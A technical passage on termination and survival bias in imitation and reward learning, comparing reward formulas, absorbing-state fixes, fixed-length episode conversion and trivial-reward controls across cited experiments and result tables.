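The positive reward causes trouble in tasks that end when the agent succeeds, as Kostrikov and colleagues show with a three-state example. The agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can go back to state 1 or move to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert reaches the goal in two steps. The question is whether an agent would rather go back once and take four.

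Write $r_{12}$ for the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2, and $r_{2g}$ for the reward for moving to the goal. The expert never goes back, so a well-trained discriminator gives that move a $D$ near zero and a positive reward near zero. The two returns are

$$\text{direct} = r_{12} + \gamma r_{2g}, \qquad \text{loop} = r_{12} + \gamma^2 r_{12} + \gamma^3 r_{2g}$$

The direct route has the higher return only if

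$$r_{12} < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_{2g}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is $0.0199/0.99 = 0.0201$. The reward for the first move must therefore be less than about 2% of the reward for the last move, even though the expert makes both.

A trained discriminator doesn't produce anything like that ratio. Half of the expert's moves go from state 1 to state 2, and so do half of the looping agent's, so the best possible $D$ for that move is 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so its best $D$ is $0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$. The rewards are $-\log(1/2) = 0.69$ and $-\log(1/3) = 1.10$, and the first is 63% of the second. (Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies both rewards by the same number, so the conclusion is the same.)

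With these rewards, going straight to the goal returns 1.78 and looping once returns 2.44. If the rewards stayed fixed, looping forever would return about 35. The direct route beats a single loop only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, which is far lower than most researchers use.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, reach a similar result for demonstrations of any length. They consider a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for other actions. An agent can follow the expert until one step before the goal and then alternate between non-expert and expert actions. The agent forgoes one reward now but receives one every second step from then on, which gives a higher discounted return whenever the discount factor is at least 0.618.

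### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

All of these distortions come from giving the absorbing state a reward of zero while the other states get rewards of one sign. In their algorithm Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by using the discriminator to set the absorbing state's reward too.

They add one extra number to the description of each state. It is 0 in ordinary states and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. When an episode terminates, their code adds a step in the absorbing state to the record, for the expert's episodes as well as the agent's. The discriminator then learns whether being in the absorbing state is typical of the expert. If its reward there is $r_a$, the last action of an episode gets credit for

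$$r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_T$ is the ordinary reward for that action. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 99 times $r_a$. Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing this term directly was much less stable than having the training algorithm estimate it, so they did the latter.

If the expert always finishes a task quickly while the agent loops until time runs out, the absorbing state appears only in the expert's data, so $D$ is high there and finishing earns a large reward. In a walking task where the agent falls and the expert doesn't, $D$ is low in the absorbing state, and the neutral formula, which DAC uses, penalizes falling. At $r_a = -2$, for example, a fall lowers the return by 198. The same code can therefore train an agent to end episodes in one task and prolong them in another, without anyone choosing the reward's sign in advance.

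Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks. One task was to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks by steering the gripper in virtual reality. With the positive reward and no treatment of the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. DAC learned quickly from the same kind of data, even though human demonstrations are noisy and often imperfect.

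The three-state example predicts this failure. The size of the improvement is harder to attribute, because DAC as published differs from the failed method in both its learned absorbing-state reward and its neutral formula. A constant reward of −0.69 per step would be a useful control here too, because success in the reaching task means touching the block in as few frames as possible, and an agent trained only to finish quickly might do rather well.

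### When episodes can end well or badly

Jena and colleagues object that the repair has only one absorbing state. If an episode can end at the goal or in a pool of lava, both endings lead to the same state and so to the same learned reward. (A separate objection is that the repair leaves the endings themselves informative.)

The discriminator can still penalise the steps that lead to the wrong ending, but the absorbing state's reward, $r_a$, may outweigh those penalties. Suppose expert-like steps earn 2, other steps earn −2, the right ending is 10 steps away and a wrong one is 2 steps away. At a discount factor of 0.99, the wrong ending has the higher return once $r_a$ exceeds about 3, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.95 under the neutral formula. If the agent then ends its episodes as often as the expert does, $D$ in the absorbing state moves toward 0.5 and the incentive to choose the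 wrong ending weakens. But the absorbing state's reward still doesn't distinguish the wrong ending from the right one.

They also object that the repair requires changing the environment's code, which isn't always possible, and that learning one more reward may slow training. To test the second objection, they built a version of DAC on PPO and found that it trained more slowly than GAIL.

Their alternative is to keep the absorbing state's reward at zero and use the neutral reward. They again assume a perfect discriminator, so the reward is $R$ for an expert action and $-R$ for any other. An agent that stops short of the goal and alternates between expert and non-expert actions gets a lower return than one that finishes, whatever the discount factor. An agent that follows the expert and then takes a wrong exit at the last step also gets a lower return.

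The argument applies only to agents that already behave almost like the expert. An agent early in training receives $-R$ on nearly every step, so it can limit its total penalty by ending the episode at once. Kostrikov and colleagues described this weakness in AIRL.

Jena and colleagues compared the rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or the lava ends the episode. The table shows success rates over three seeds with 20 episodes each. All the methods except the constants used 1,000 expert episodes of about 10 steps.

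| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The two constant rows are trivial-reward baselines. In Empty, the constant reward of −0.69 succeeds every time, so the other three methods' perfect scores don't show what their discriminators learned. In DistShift, the same constant succeeds in 65% of episodes, so DAC's 76% is only a modest improvement. In RedBlueDoors, it never succeeds, so all success there depends on the demonstrations.

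GoToDoor is the most striking case, because DAC does worse than the constant reward. Jena and colleagues explain that an agent given a negative constant reward heads for the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. DAC's 26% is about what an agent would get by ignoring the colours. This fits their objection well, although they tested their own version of DAC and used only three seeds.

The evidence for neutral rewards over negative ones is weaker than the evidence against DAC. In the three worlds with bad endings, the neutral reward led by about two, five and seven successes out of 60. All five worlds reward an agent for finishing, so none tests whether a neutral reward can teach a robot to stay upright.

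### Neutral rewards in tasks that end in failure

Wang (2021) ran that test in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, comparing eight formulas on six simulated control tasks using GAIL with PPO, five expert demonstrations and five seeds. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the expert.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
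|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.101 | 0.966 | 1.101 | 1.007 | 0.913 | 1.069 |
| Positive, $D$ itself | 1.106 | 0.895 | 1.099 | 1.007 | 0.924 | 1.080 |
| Positive, $e^D$ | −0.008 | 0.698 | 1.107 | 0.562 | 0.913 | 0.243 |
| Negative, $\log D$ | 0.014 | 0.020 | 1.104 | −0.004 | 0.887 | −0.001 |
| Neutral | 0.014 | 0.324 | 1.105 | −0.004 | 0.912 | −0.001 |

In Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where a robot that falls over ends the episode, the neutral reward did no better than random behaviour. Its scores match those of the negative reward to three decimal places. Most likely, both rewards taught the robots to fall immediately, because the neutral reward was negative early in training and the robots never got past that stage. The formula hardly mattered in HalfCheetah and Reacher, as one would expect when episodes have a fixed length.

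All the positive formulas except $e^D$ reached expert level on Hopper, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues reached only a third of that level with a constant reward. Staying upright can't account for expert-level performance, so the discriminator must also have taught the robot to move. The formula $e^D$ gives at least 1 per step, however poor the imitation, and at most 2.7. Wang suspects that such high rewards for unconvincing steps harm early learning. The formula can also be seen as $D$ plus a large survival bonus, which would make it another case of a bonus so large that it outweighs the rest of the reward.

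Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine and that the bias toward ending episodes is more common. The second conclusion depends heavily on the tasks, because none of the six mainly requires the agent to finish quickly. Wang therefore never tested the positive reward on the kind of task in which it fails. The training algorithm also matters. In BipedalWalker, the agent trained with the neutral reward imitated the expert very well when Wang replaced PPO with TD3, another standard algorithm.

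### Constant rewards inside Coherent Soft Imitation Learning

Watson and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between a learned reward and constants of both signs. Their method, CSIL, has no discriminator. It first trains a policy to clone the expert's actions, and then defines the reward for an action as

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the cloned policy, $p$ chooses actions uniformly at random, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. In familiar states, the reward is positive for actions that the clone favours and negative for those it avoids. In unfamiliar states, the clone should revert to random choice, which makes the reward about zero. The cloned policy is already optimal for this reward under the method's assumptions, so reinforcement learning can start from the clone without first destroying what it learned.

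The reward is typically positive for good behaviour, and Watson and colleagues found that this initially made CSIL unsuitable for robot-arm tasks that end in success. They fixed this by calculating the highest value the reward could take and subtracting it, which makes the reward negative everywhere. In this version, they chose the reward's sign themselves because they knew how the tasks end, rather than learning it from the demonstrations.

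To see how much the reward's sign contributed, they replaced CSIL's learned reward with a constant, +1 in Hopper and Walker and −1 in the robot-arm tasks, and left the rest of CSIL unchanged.

| Task | What the robot does | Constant | Was the constant enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Hops on one leg | +1 | Yes |
| Walker | Walks on two legs | +1 | No |
| Lift | Picks up an object | −1 | Yes |
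| NutAssemblySquare | Fits a square nut onto a peg | −1 | No |

Across the tasks, the learned reward did about as well as the constant reward or better. In the robot-arm tasks, its advantage was greatest with few demonstrations, and its results varied less. Success in Hopper and Lift is therefore weak evidence for the learned reward, and Walker and NutAssemblySquare are better tests of it.

Kostrikov and colleagues' agent in the untrained-discriminator experiment had never seen an expert, but each of these agents starts as a clone of one, and CSIL also penalises it for straying far from the clone. A reward of +1 is therefore enough here if it corrects the clone's tendency to fall. The comparison is a fair test of the reward because the learned-reward agent has the same advantages, but it doesn't show that +1 alone can teach a robot to hop. A run with zero reward would show how much of the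 score the clone and the penalty already provide.

### Reward bias in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers treat the sign of the reward as a known problem and handle it in different ways. The most detailed treatment is *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* by Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), who trained simulated road users to imitate recorded traffic, using the neutral formula. A vehicle's episode ends if it collides or leaves the road. The discriminator usually identifies simulated driving correctly, so the average reward is negative, and vehicles often learn to end their episodes as fast as possible by crashing.

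The group's earlier remedy was to add 5 to every reward. Whether that is enough depends on the discriminator. If $D$ is 0.1 on every simulated step, the neutral reward is −2.2 and the total is +2.8, so a vehicle collects more reward by staying on the road. If a sharper discriminator gives 0.001, the neutral reward is −6.9 and the total is −1.9, so a vehicle can again avoid further negative reward by crashing. A better discriminator can therefore train worse drivers, which also makes it hard to compare two discriminator designs fairly.

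Konstantinidis and colleagues replaced the fixed 5 with an offset that they recompute in each round of training:

$$c = r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{mean}}$$

Here $r_{\text{mean}}$ is the current average of the learned reward on simulated driving, and $r_{\text{target}}$ is the average they want. In effect, this replaces the learned reward's own survival bonus with one of a chosen size. The table shows their results, with seven seeds, from making this change to an existing model. Position error is the distance between the simulated and the real road user at the end of a 10-second scene.

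| Test | Collisions, fixed offset | Collisions, adaptive offset | Position error, fixed | Position error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario data | 1.09% | 0.67% | 7.86 m | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION data | 1.38% | 0.70% | 8.51 m | 9.05 m |
| Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION | 5.54% | 3.24% | 16.05 m | 14.44 m |

Collisions fell in all three tests, but on the INTERACTION data the driving became somewhat less like the recordings. Most of these differences are not much larger than the spread between seeds. The trade-off is clearer in a second experiment, in which Konstantinidis and colleagues raised the target from 1 to 39. Vehicles generally became safer as the target rose, while position error first fell and then rose as survival began to outweigh realism in the vehicles' behavior. On the DeepScenario data, the rise began at a target of about 9.

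They chose targets of 9 and 33 for the two datasets. At their discount factor of 0.95, a bonus of 33 per step totals up to 660 in discounted future reward, so a vehicle loses a lot by crashing. Much of the low collision rate may come from this constant. Training an agent on the constant alone would show how much. Position error would show what the discriminator adds, because an agent can stay on the road without ending up where a real driver did.

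Some work on robot locomotion still uses rewards that can't be negative. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) takes the output of a discriminator, which isn't a probability, and converts it into a reward with the formula $1 - 0.25(D-1)^2$, bounded between 0 and 1. An output of 0, roughly what one would expect from an untrained network, gives a reward of 0.75, slightly more than the 0.69 in the Hopper experiment. The full reward also includes terms for speed and penalties for unwanted motion, so the weights on these terms determine whether the total is still a survival bonus. The survival bonus in *HuMBLE* also keeps the total reward positive.

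The closest recent counterpart to a trivial-reward baseline comes from robot manipulation. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson et al., 2026) used an improved version of CSIL to refine pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. Most of the simulated tasks came from the MimicGen benchmark, where the reinforcement-learning baselines received −1 at every step until the task succeeded. One of these baselines started from the same kind of cloned policy and the same initial data as the learned-reward agent, so it was a closely matched control for the learned reward.

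With the learned reward, the robot matched or improved on pi-0.5's performance on all six tasks and succeeded at least 90% of the time on five. Scherer and colleagues report that it also outperformed the baselines. They present the −1 reward as ordinary task feedback, and it is, because they want the robot to finish quickly. The learned reward avoids the initial drop in performance that often occurs when reinforcement learning takes over from a cloned policy. The comparison is good evidence that the learned reward makes these tasks easier to learn but, as in MountainCar, weaker evidence that it describes the task better than "finish soon" does.

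## Taking away the information in episode endings

A control run measures how much an agent gains from survival alone. Experimenters can instead change the environment so that the agent gains nothing just by surviving and must learn about the task from the learned reward. One method runs every episode to the same length, even after the agent fails or succeeds. Another starts a new episode without showing the agent that the last one ended. seals, a toolkit for testing reward learning, includes code for both methods, described in its documentation under *Utilities*.

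### Continuing the episode after a fall

Suppose a simulated robot falls after 10 steps in a task with a 1,000-step limit. Normally the episode would end there, but the seals code continues it for the remaining 990 steps. During those steps, the code stops running the simulator and ignores the agent's actions. It returns the same observation every time, either the last one from the original episode, showing the fallen robot, or one the experimenter has chosen. The learned reward scores this observation 990 times.

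When episodes continue after a fall, a constant reward of +1 with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a return of 100 whether or not the robot falls, so the robot can't learn to stay up from it. A learned reward can still train the robot to stay up, but only if it is lower after a fall. If the reward is 0.6 per step while the robot is upright and 0.2 afterwards, falling after 10 steps gives a return of about 24, and staying up gives 60. If the reward is 0.7 afterwards, the same fall gives about 69, which is more than staying up. In the original task, both rewards would have trained the robot to stay up, because it received no more reward after a fall.

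In tasks that would normally end in success, the agent instead stays at the goal. A learned reward for MountainCar therefore has to be higher at the top of the slope than in the valley to give the agent an incentive to climb.

An experimenter can easily undo the conversion by accident. The seals code gives a reward of zero in the frozen state by default, which makes sense for the true reward. But if the experimenter adds the +1 before the conversion, the agent gets +1 only until the fall and zero afterwards, so it is a live-long baseline again. The learned or constant reward has to replace the environment's reward after the conversion, so that it also covers the frozen steps.

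The frozen observation may also be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If the demonstrators never fell and no preference clip shows a fallen robot, the model's output for that observation is close to arbitrary, and the agent receives it as reward hundreds of times. Including some of these steps in the training clips would help. In a physics simulator, the experimenter can also keep the simulation running after the fall, so that the robot lies on the floor and can try to get up.

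### Hiding the end of the episode

When a game ends, the other piece of seals code starts a new one and returns its first frame as though it followed from the agent's last action. The agent receives no signal that the game ended, so after a death the training algorithm uses its estimate of the return from the start of a new game instead of setting the future return to zero.

Hiding episode endings stops a constant reward from encouraging survival, because the start of a new game is worth as much as any other state. When the reward varies, an agent that dies loses the difference between the value of its current state and the value of the start. A good learned reward can discourage death this way, but so can some rewards that contain no information about the task. If the reward is $t/1000$ at step $t$ of each game and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that goes on surviving has a discounted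 return of about 10 from the start of a game and about 60 from step 500. Dying at step 500 would lower its return by about 50, so it still learns to survive.

The agent may also be able to see the restart. PavelCz (2022) pointed out in *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper*, a proposed change to the seals code, that the jump from the last frame of one game to the first frame of the next could leak information to a reward model. The risk is greatest in games where the reward usually comes at the end. The proposed fix returns the real last frame, then adds a step with zero reward that leads to the new game. A reviewer objected that the added step is also a fake transition and that zero isn't a safe choice for every reward function. For instance, if all other rewards are negative, zero is the best reward available.

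Code can still recover the information the experimenter tried to hide by reading other fields that the software reports. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, amy12xx notes that Gym also reports whether a time limit ended the episode, and that some robot environments report whether the agent reached its goal.

### Curiosity without a survival bonus

Burda and colleagues hid the endings to find out what an agent learns from curiosity alone. Their agent uses one network to turn each frame into a short list of numbers, and a second to predict the next list from the current one and the agent's action. The reward is the squared prediction error, so the agent gets more reward in situations it can't yet predict.

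This reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so it would also have been a survival bonus if deaths had ended the agent's returns. Burda and colleagues write that many Atari games become too simple when the agent is told that an episode has ended. They therefore let the estimate of future return continue past death, so that dying became an ordinary event for the agent, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

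Dying usually earned the agent little curiosity reward, because it sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the ball breaks them, so prediction errors stay high. After the last life, the wall is whole again and easy to predict. The agent therefore played to stay alive, although it received no reward for survival itself.

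They ran this agent on 48 Atari games without showing it the game score. It scored higher than random play in 75% of them with features from a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken, and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. (A chart caption in the same paper gives 71% and 67%, apparently because it counts games in which the agent was ahead for most of training.) In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

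In Pong, the agent was maximizing the number of times the ball bounced, not trying to win, so its episodes kept getting longer after its score had stopped improving. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

When the endings are hidden, a constant survival bonus can't explain a score well above random play, but such a score still doesn't show that the learned reward captured the task. Curiosity contains no information about the task either, and agents trained on it beat random play in most of the games. With hidden endings, an agent trained on curiosity is probably a much harder control to beat than one trained on +1, which should stay near random play.

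### Learning from preferences without endings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on rewards learned from people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. To make sure the agents learned from these choices, the researchers removed variable-length episodes, because endings such as a fall or a death would have given the agents information about the task even with the true reward hidden.

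In the robot tasks, they replaced each ending with a penalty in the true reward for the same condition, such as falling over. The agent never saw this penalty and had to learn about it from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they still reset the game after a death but didn't tell the agent about lost lives or the end of the game. When the judge was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, they added a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong. Human judges got this information from their instructions, which described a clip in which the player dies as "definitely bad".

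The agent could therefore still learn to avoid dying, but only if the reward model had learned from the preferences that dying was bad.

Removing the endings also made it safe to choose any overall level for the reward, which comparisons of equally long clips don't determine. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to have a mean of zero.

The same appendix lists the standard Atari settings they used, and one of these ends an episode whenever the player loses a life. That would give the agent the signal they say they withheld. They presumably changed that setting, but anyone repeating the experiment should check.

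Brown and colleagues later used the same seven Atari games for D-REX, which allows a rough comparison. In Breakout, agents that learned from the program's preferences scored about 20, or 50 with enough comparisons. The live-long agent, which had no preferences but did have episode endings, scored 69. The two groups used different training algorithms, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the endings raise the score. The lower scores also don't show that the preference-trained agents learned less from their reward than a D-REX agent did.

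A reward model can also lead an agent to survive without winning when episode endings are hidden. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. The fault here was in the learned reward, which captured only part of the true reward.

### The imitation library's rule

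The maintainers of the imitation library strongly recommend evaluating reward learning and imitation learning only in tasks with fixed-length episodes. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL, or to learn a reward from preferences, in a task with variable-length episodes. Users can override the check, but the maintainers say they won't improve their algorithms for such tasks because they wouldn't consider that real progress. The library's paper, *imitation* (2022), gives the same advice and says that variable-length episodes have confounded earlier evaluations.

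The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, a related method in which an expert corrects the agent's actions. Both learn from individual steps and don't use episode length, so they can't exploit an episode's ending. This makes comparisons with them unfair in tasks with endings. If GAIL beats cloning at CartPole, part of its lead may come from information that cloning doesn't use.

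Discriminator-Actor-Critic corrects the bias toward long or short episodes by learning a reward for the absorbing state. The maintainers accept that this works, but they object that it lets every algorithm exploit the information in the ending equally well. In CartPole, for example, an algorithm with this correction can learn from the demonstrations that falling is bad, so it no longer needs a lucky choice of reward formula. This makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but an algorithm can still get a perfect score by learning one fact about endings.

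The objection is sound for CartPole and weaker for harder tasks. In the four-door grid world that Jena and colleagues used, an agent given a constant negative reward opened the right door in only 38% of episodes, so it needed more than the episode ending to do well. One of the maintainers' three exceptions covers such tasks, where the ending is simple but the behaviour is complex. The other two cover studies of the bias and automated tests that check whether the code still runs. A live-long control run counts as a study of the bias, so anyone using the library for such a run has to switch the check off.

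### The seals environments

The same group maintains seals, the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications. The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) divides the suite into small diagnostic tasks and "renovated" versions of well-known benchmarks.

Freire and colleagues introduced the diagnostic tasks in DERAIL. The two EarlyTerm tasks deliberately test for termination bias, and the rest isolate other abilities. In one, the agent has to find the centre of a grid while its observation contains 20 irrelevant random numbers. In another, it has to make 10 correct two-way choices in a row before it receives any reward. Random play succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, and a survival bonus would not help the agent choose correctly.

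The renovated benchmarks remove other sources of information about the reward, such as episode endings or a score in the observation. They also add to the observation anything missing that a reward model needs to compute the true reward. For example, if a robot earns reward for the distance it covers, the observation has to include its position, or a reward model could fail for lack of that information.

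The seals project modifies its simulated robot environments more than its Atari games. According to its *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the Atari games have episodes of constant length, but most still show the score on the screen. Because a reward model could learn to read the score, Brown and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues both covered it, and experimenters who use the seals games should do the same. The developers still describe the project as an early beta.

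### The case for keeping endings

An episode's ending can contain information that people intended the agent to have. For example, a passenger who stops a self-driving car is expressing a preference, and hiding the stop from the agent discards that information.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this situation. An overseer watches the agent and adds up a hidden cost for each thing it does. At step $h$, the overseer ends the episode with probability

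$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(b - (c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_h)\right)}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $b$ sets the overseer's patience. With $b = 5$, the chance of a stop is 0.7% per step while the total cost is zero, 12% when it reaches 3 and 50% when it reaches 5. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

The stop may come long after the behaviour that caused it. For example, a passenger may tolerate two sharp turns and stop the car at a third, milder one. An agent that attributes the stop only to its last action would misidentify the cause. Tennenholtz and colleagues instead fit the hidden costs to the whole record, including the steps where the overseer let the agent continue. They report that their method did significantly better than several alternatives, including a plain penalty for each stop, in driving and simplified Atari games.

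How much an agent can learn from an episode's ending depends on what the overseer objects to. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes the two extremes. If the overseer stops the agent whenever it departs from the best action, a policy that is never stopped must be the best policy. If the overseer stops it only for one bad action in one state, nearly any policy can avoid being stopped, including many useless ones.

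Pronovost and colleagues give the example of a simulated lander that an overseer stops if it descends too quickly near the ground. An earlier method that learned only to avoid stops kept the craft hovering and never landed it, much like the live-long agent in Seaquest. They prove that, among policies that never trigger a stop, this method in effect optimises a reward of zero. Their own method also favours actions that an existing, imperfect policy would take, and with it the craft landed. So even when people supply the endings, it is worth running a control that uses only those endings, to show how much of the task they convey.

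Fixed-length episodes also slow training. Suppose an untrained robot falls after 20 steps. If each episode ends when the robot falls, a million training steps contain 50,000 attempts to stand. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the same million steps contain only 1,000 attempts, and the robot spends 98% of the time on the floor. The imitation maintainers acknowledge that ending episodes early increases the share of training data in which the agent's actions still matter.

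Some recent benchmarks keep endings for this reason. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a platform for training simulated animals to reproduce recorded movements, ends an episode when the body's position, orientation or joint angles drift too far from the recording. An agent can survive only by following the recording fairly closely, so a reward of +1 per step would contain a good deal of information about the task, and a live-long control could be very strong. Two other recent projects also kept endings that depend on what the agent does. A collision ends the episode in the driving simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, and the robot tasks used by Scherer and colleagues run until the robot succeeds. These few examples suggest that the advice to use fixed-length tasks has not become standard practice.

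Finally, PavelCz says that the seals code that hides endings changes the task, and this can change which agent looks better. Suppose one Atari agent scores 100 points per game and dies after 500 steps, while another scores 150 and dies after 1,500. The second has the better published score, but over a fixed 15,000 steps of repeated games it collects 1,500 points, while the first collects 3,000. Testing both agents in the original game after training avoids this problem, because the endings matter to the training algorithm but not to a finished policy.

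Hiding endings can even prevent an agent from learning from the true reward. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this with A2C, a standard training algorithm, on a small game called Catch. The agent scored 0.996 with the end signal and 0.0007 without it, although the game still restarted as before. An artificial signal every 29 steps brought the score back to 0.992. A different agent, trained on a simplified Breakout, scored only slightly lower without the signal. If an agent with a learned reward fails in a converted task, the algorithm may therefore be at fault. Training the agent with the true reward in the same converted task would show whether it is.

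### Choosing between conversion and a control

Conversion suits work on new algorithms, where the experimenter can choose the tasks and wants to know whether the reward model learned anything by itself. It is especially useful for rewards learned from equal-length clips, since such clips don't determine the rewards' overall level. Training without automatic endings is also a more realistic test if the robot or program won't have them in real use.

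A control is the better choice when the endings will be there in real use, when people supply them, or when the results must be comparable with published scores. It requires one more set of training runs and leaves the environment unchanged.

Running an experiment with and without early endings lets an experimenter estimate how much the endings contribute. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this design in Hopper to study a different question: how much harm is done by a technique that rewrites stored experience as though the agent had been pursuing a different goal. Early endings made the harm much worse but didn't create it, since two robots whose episodes never end early were among the worst affected.

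The same design needs a few more agents to test a learned reward. The scores below are invented, and all represent the trained agents' performance in the original task.

| Training reward | Trained with endings | Trained without endings |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 10 | 10 |
| Constant +1 | 80 | 10 |
| Learned reward | 90 | 35 |
| True reward | 100 | 95 |

The true reward still trains a good agent without endings, so the algorithm still works after the conversion. The learned reward contains some useful information, because it raises the score from 10 to 35 on its own. But most of the score of 90 it reached in the original task depended on the endings. If the true reward had also dropped to 35, the experimenter would have learned only that the algorithm needs the end signal, and would need to try another algorithm before concluding that the reward was at fault.

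## Trivial rewards when the agent learns from stored data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a stored dataset and never acts in the environment during training. The dataset lists the states, actions, rewards and next states that other policies produced. Offline learning suits tasks where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. To test a trivial reward, the experimenter replaces the dataset's rewards, for example with zeros, and trains as usual.

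An offline agent can learn a good policy even from a reward of zero if competent policies produced its dataset. This is because many offline algorithms partly copy the recorded actions and avoid actions that the dataset doesn't cover. They avoid those actions because the agent can't test during training whether an untried action is as good as it estimates.

### How a reward of zero becomes copying

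Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a simple offline algorithm, trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions but gives some of them more weight than others. The weight of an action is

$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the return that followed the action in the dataset, $V(s)$ is the estimated average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours actions that did better than average. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are zero too, so every action has a weight of 1 and AWR becomes behavioural cloning.

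A constant reward also gives equal weights if all recordings from a state last equally long. If they don't, the policy can learn from when episodes end, as it can online. Suppose one recording ends 10 steps after a state and another ends after 100. With a reward of +1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their returns are 9.6 and 63.4, and the average is 36.5. At $\beta = 20$, the weights are about 0.26 and 3.8, so the policy imitates the longer recording about 15 times as strongly. With a reward of −1, it favors the shorter recording instead.

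### D4RL with the rewards removed

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) wanted to test a method that learns a reward from comparisons between stored clips. They first checked which datasets needed a reward at all. They trained AWR on 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning, in separate runs with the true reward, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. They averaged each result over three seeds.

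Each dataset is named for the policy or policies that produced it. "Random" data comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one and "expert" from a well-trained one. "Medium-replay" data comes from the many policies an agent has while training to medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data. The table shows ten of the 17. Its random-policy column gives the score for taking random actions.

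| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| Flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
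| HalfCheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0% |
| Hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0% |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0% |
| Kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0% |
| Kitchen-mixed | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.7% |

The last column measures how much performance drops without the true reward:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(\text{true} - \text{best},\ 0)}{\text{true} - \text{worst}} \times 100\%$$

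In this formula, "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest scores among the average reward, the zero reward and the random policy. For Maze2D-umaze, the true reward beats the best alternative by $104.4 - 56.5 = 47.9$ points and the worst by $104.4 - 49.5 = 54.9$, so the degradation is about 87%. For HalfCheetah-medium, the same differences are 111.6 and 4,381.8, which gives 2.5%. For Hopper-medium, the average reward scores higher than the true one, so the degradation is zero.

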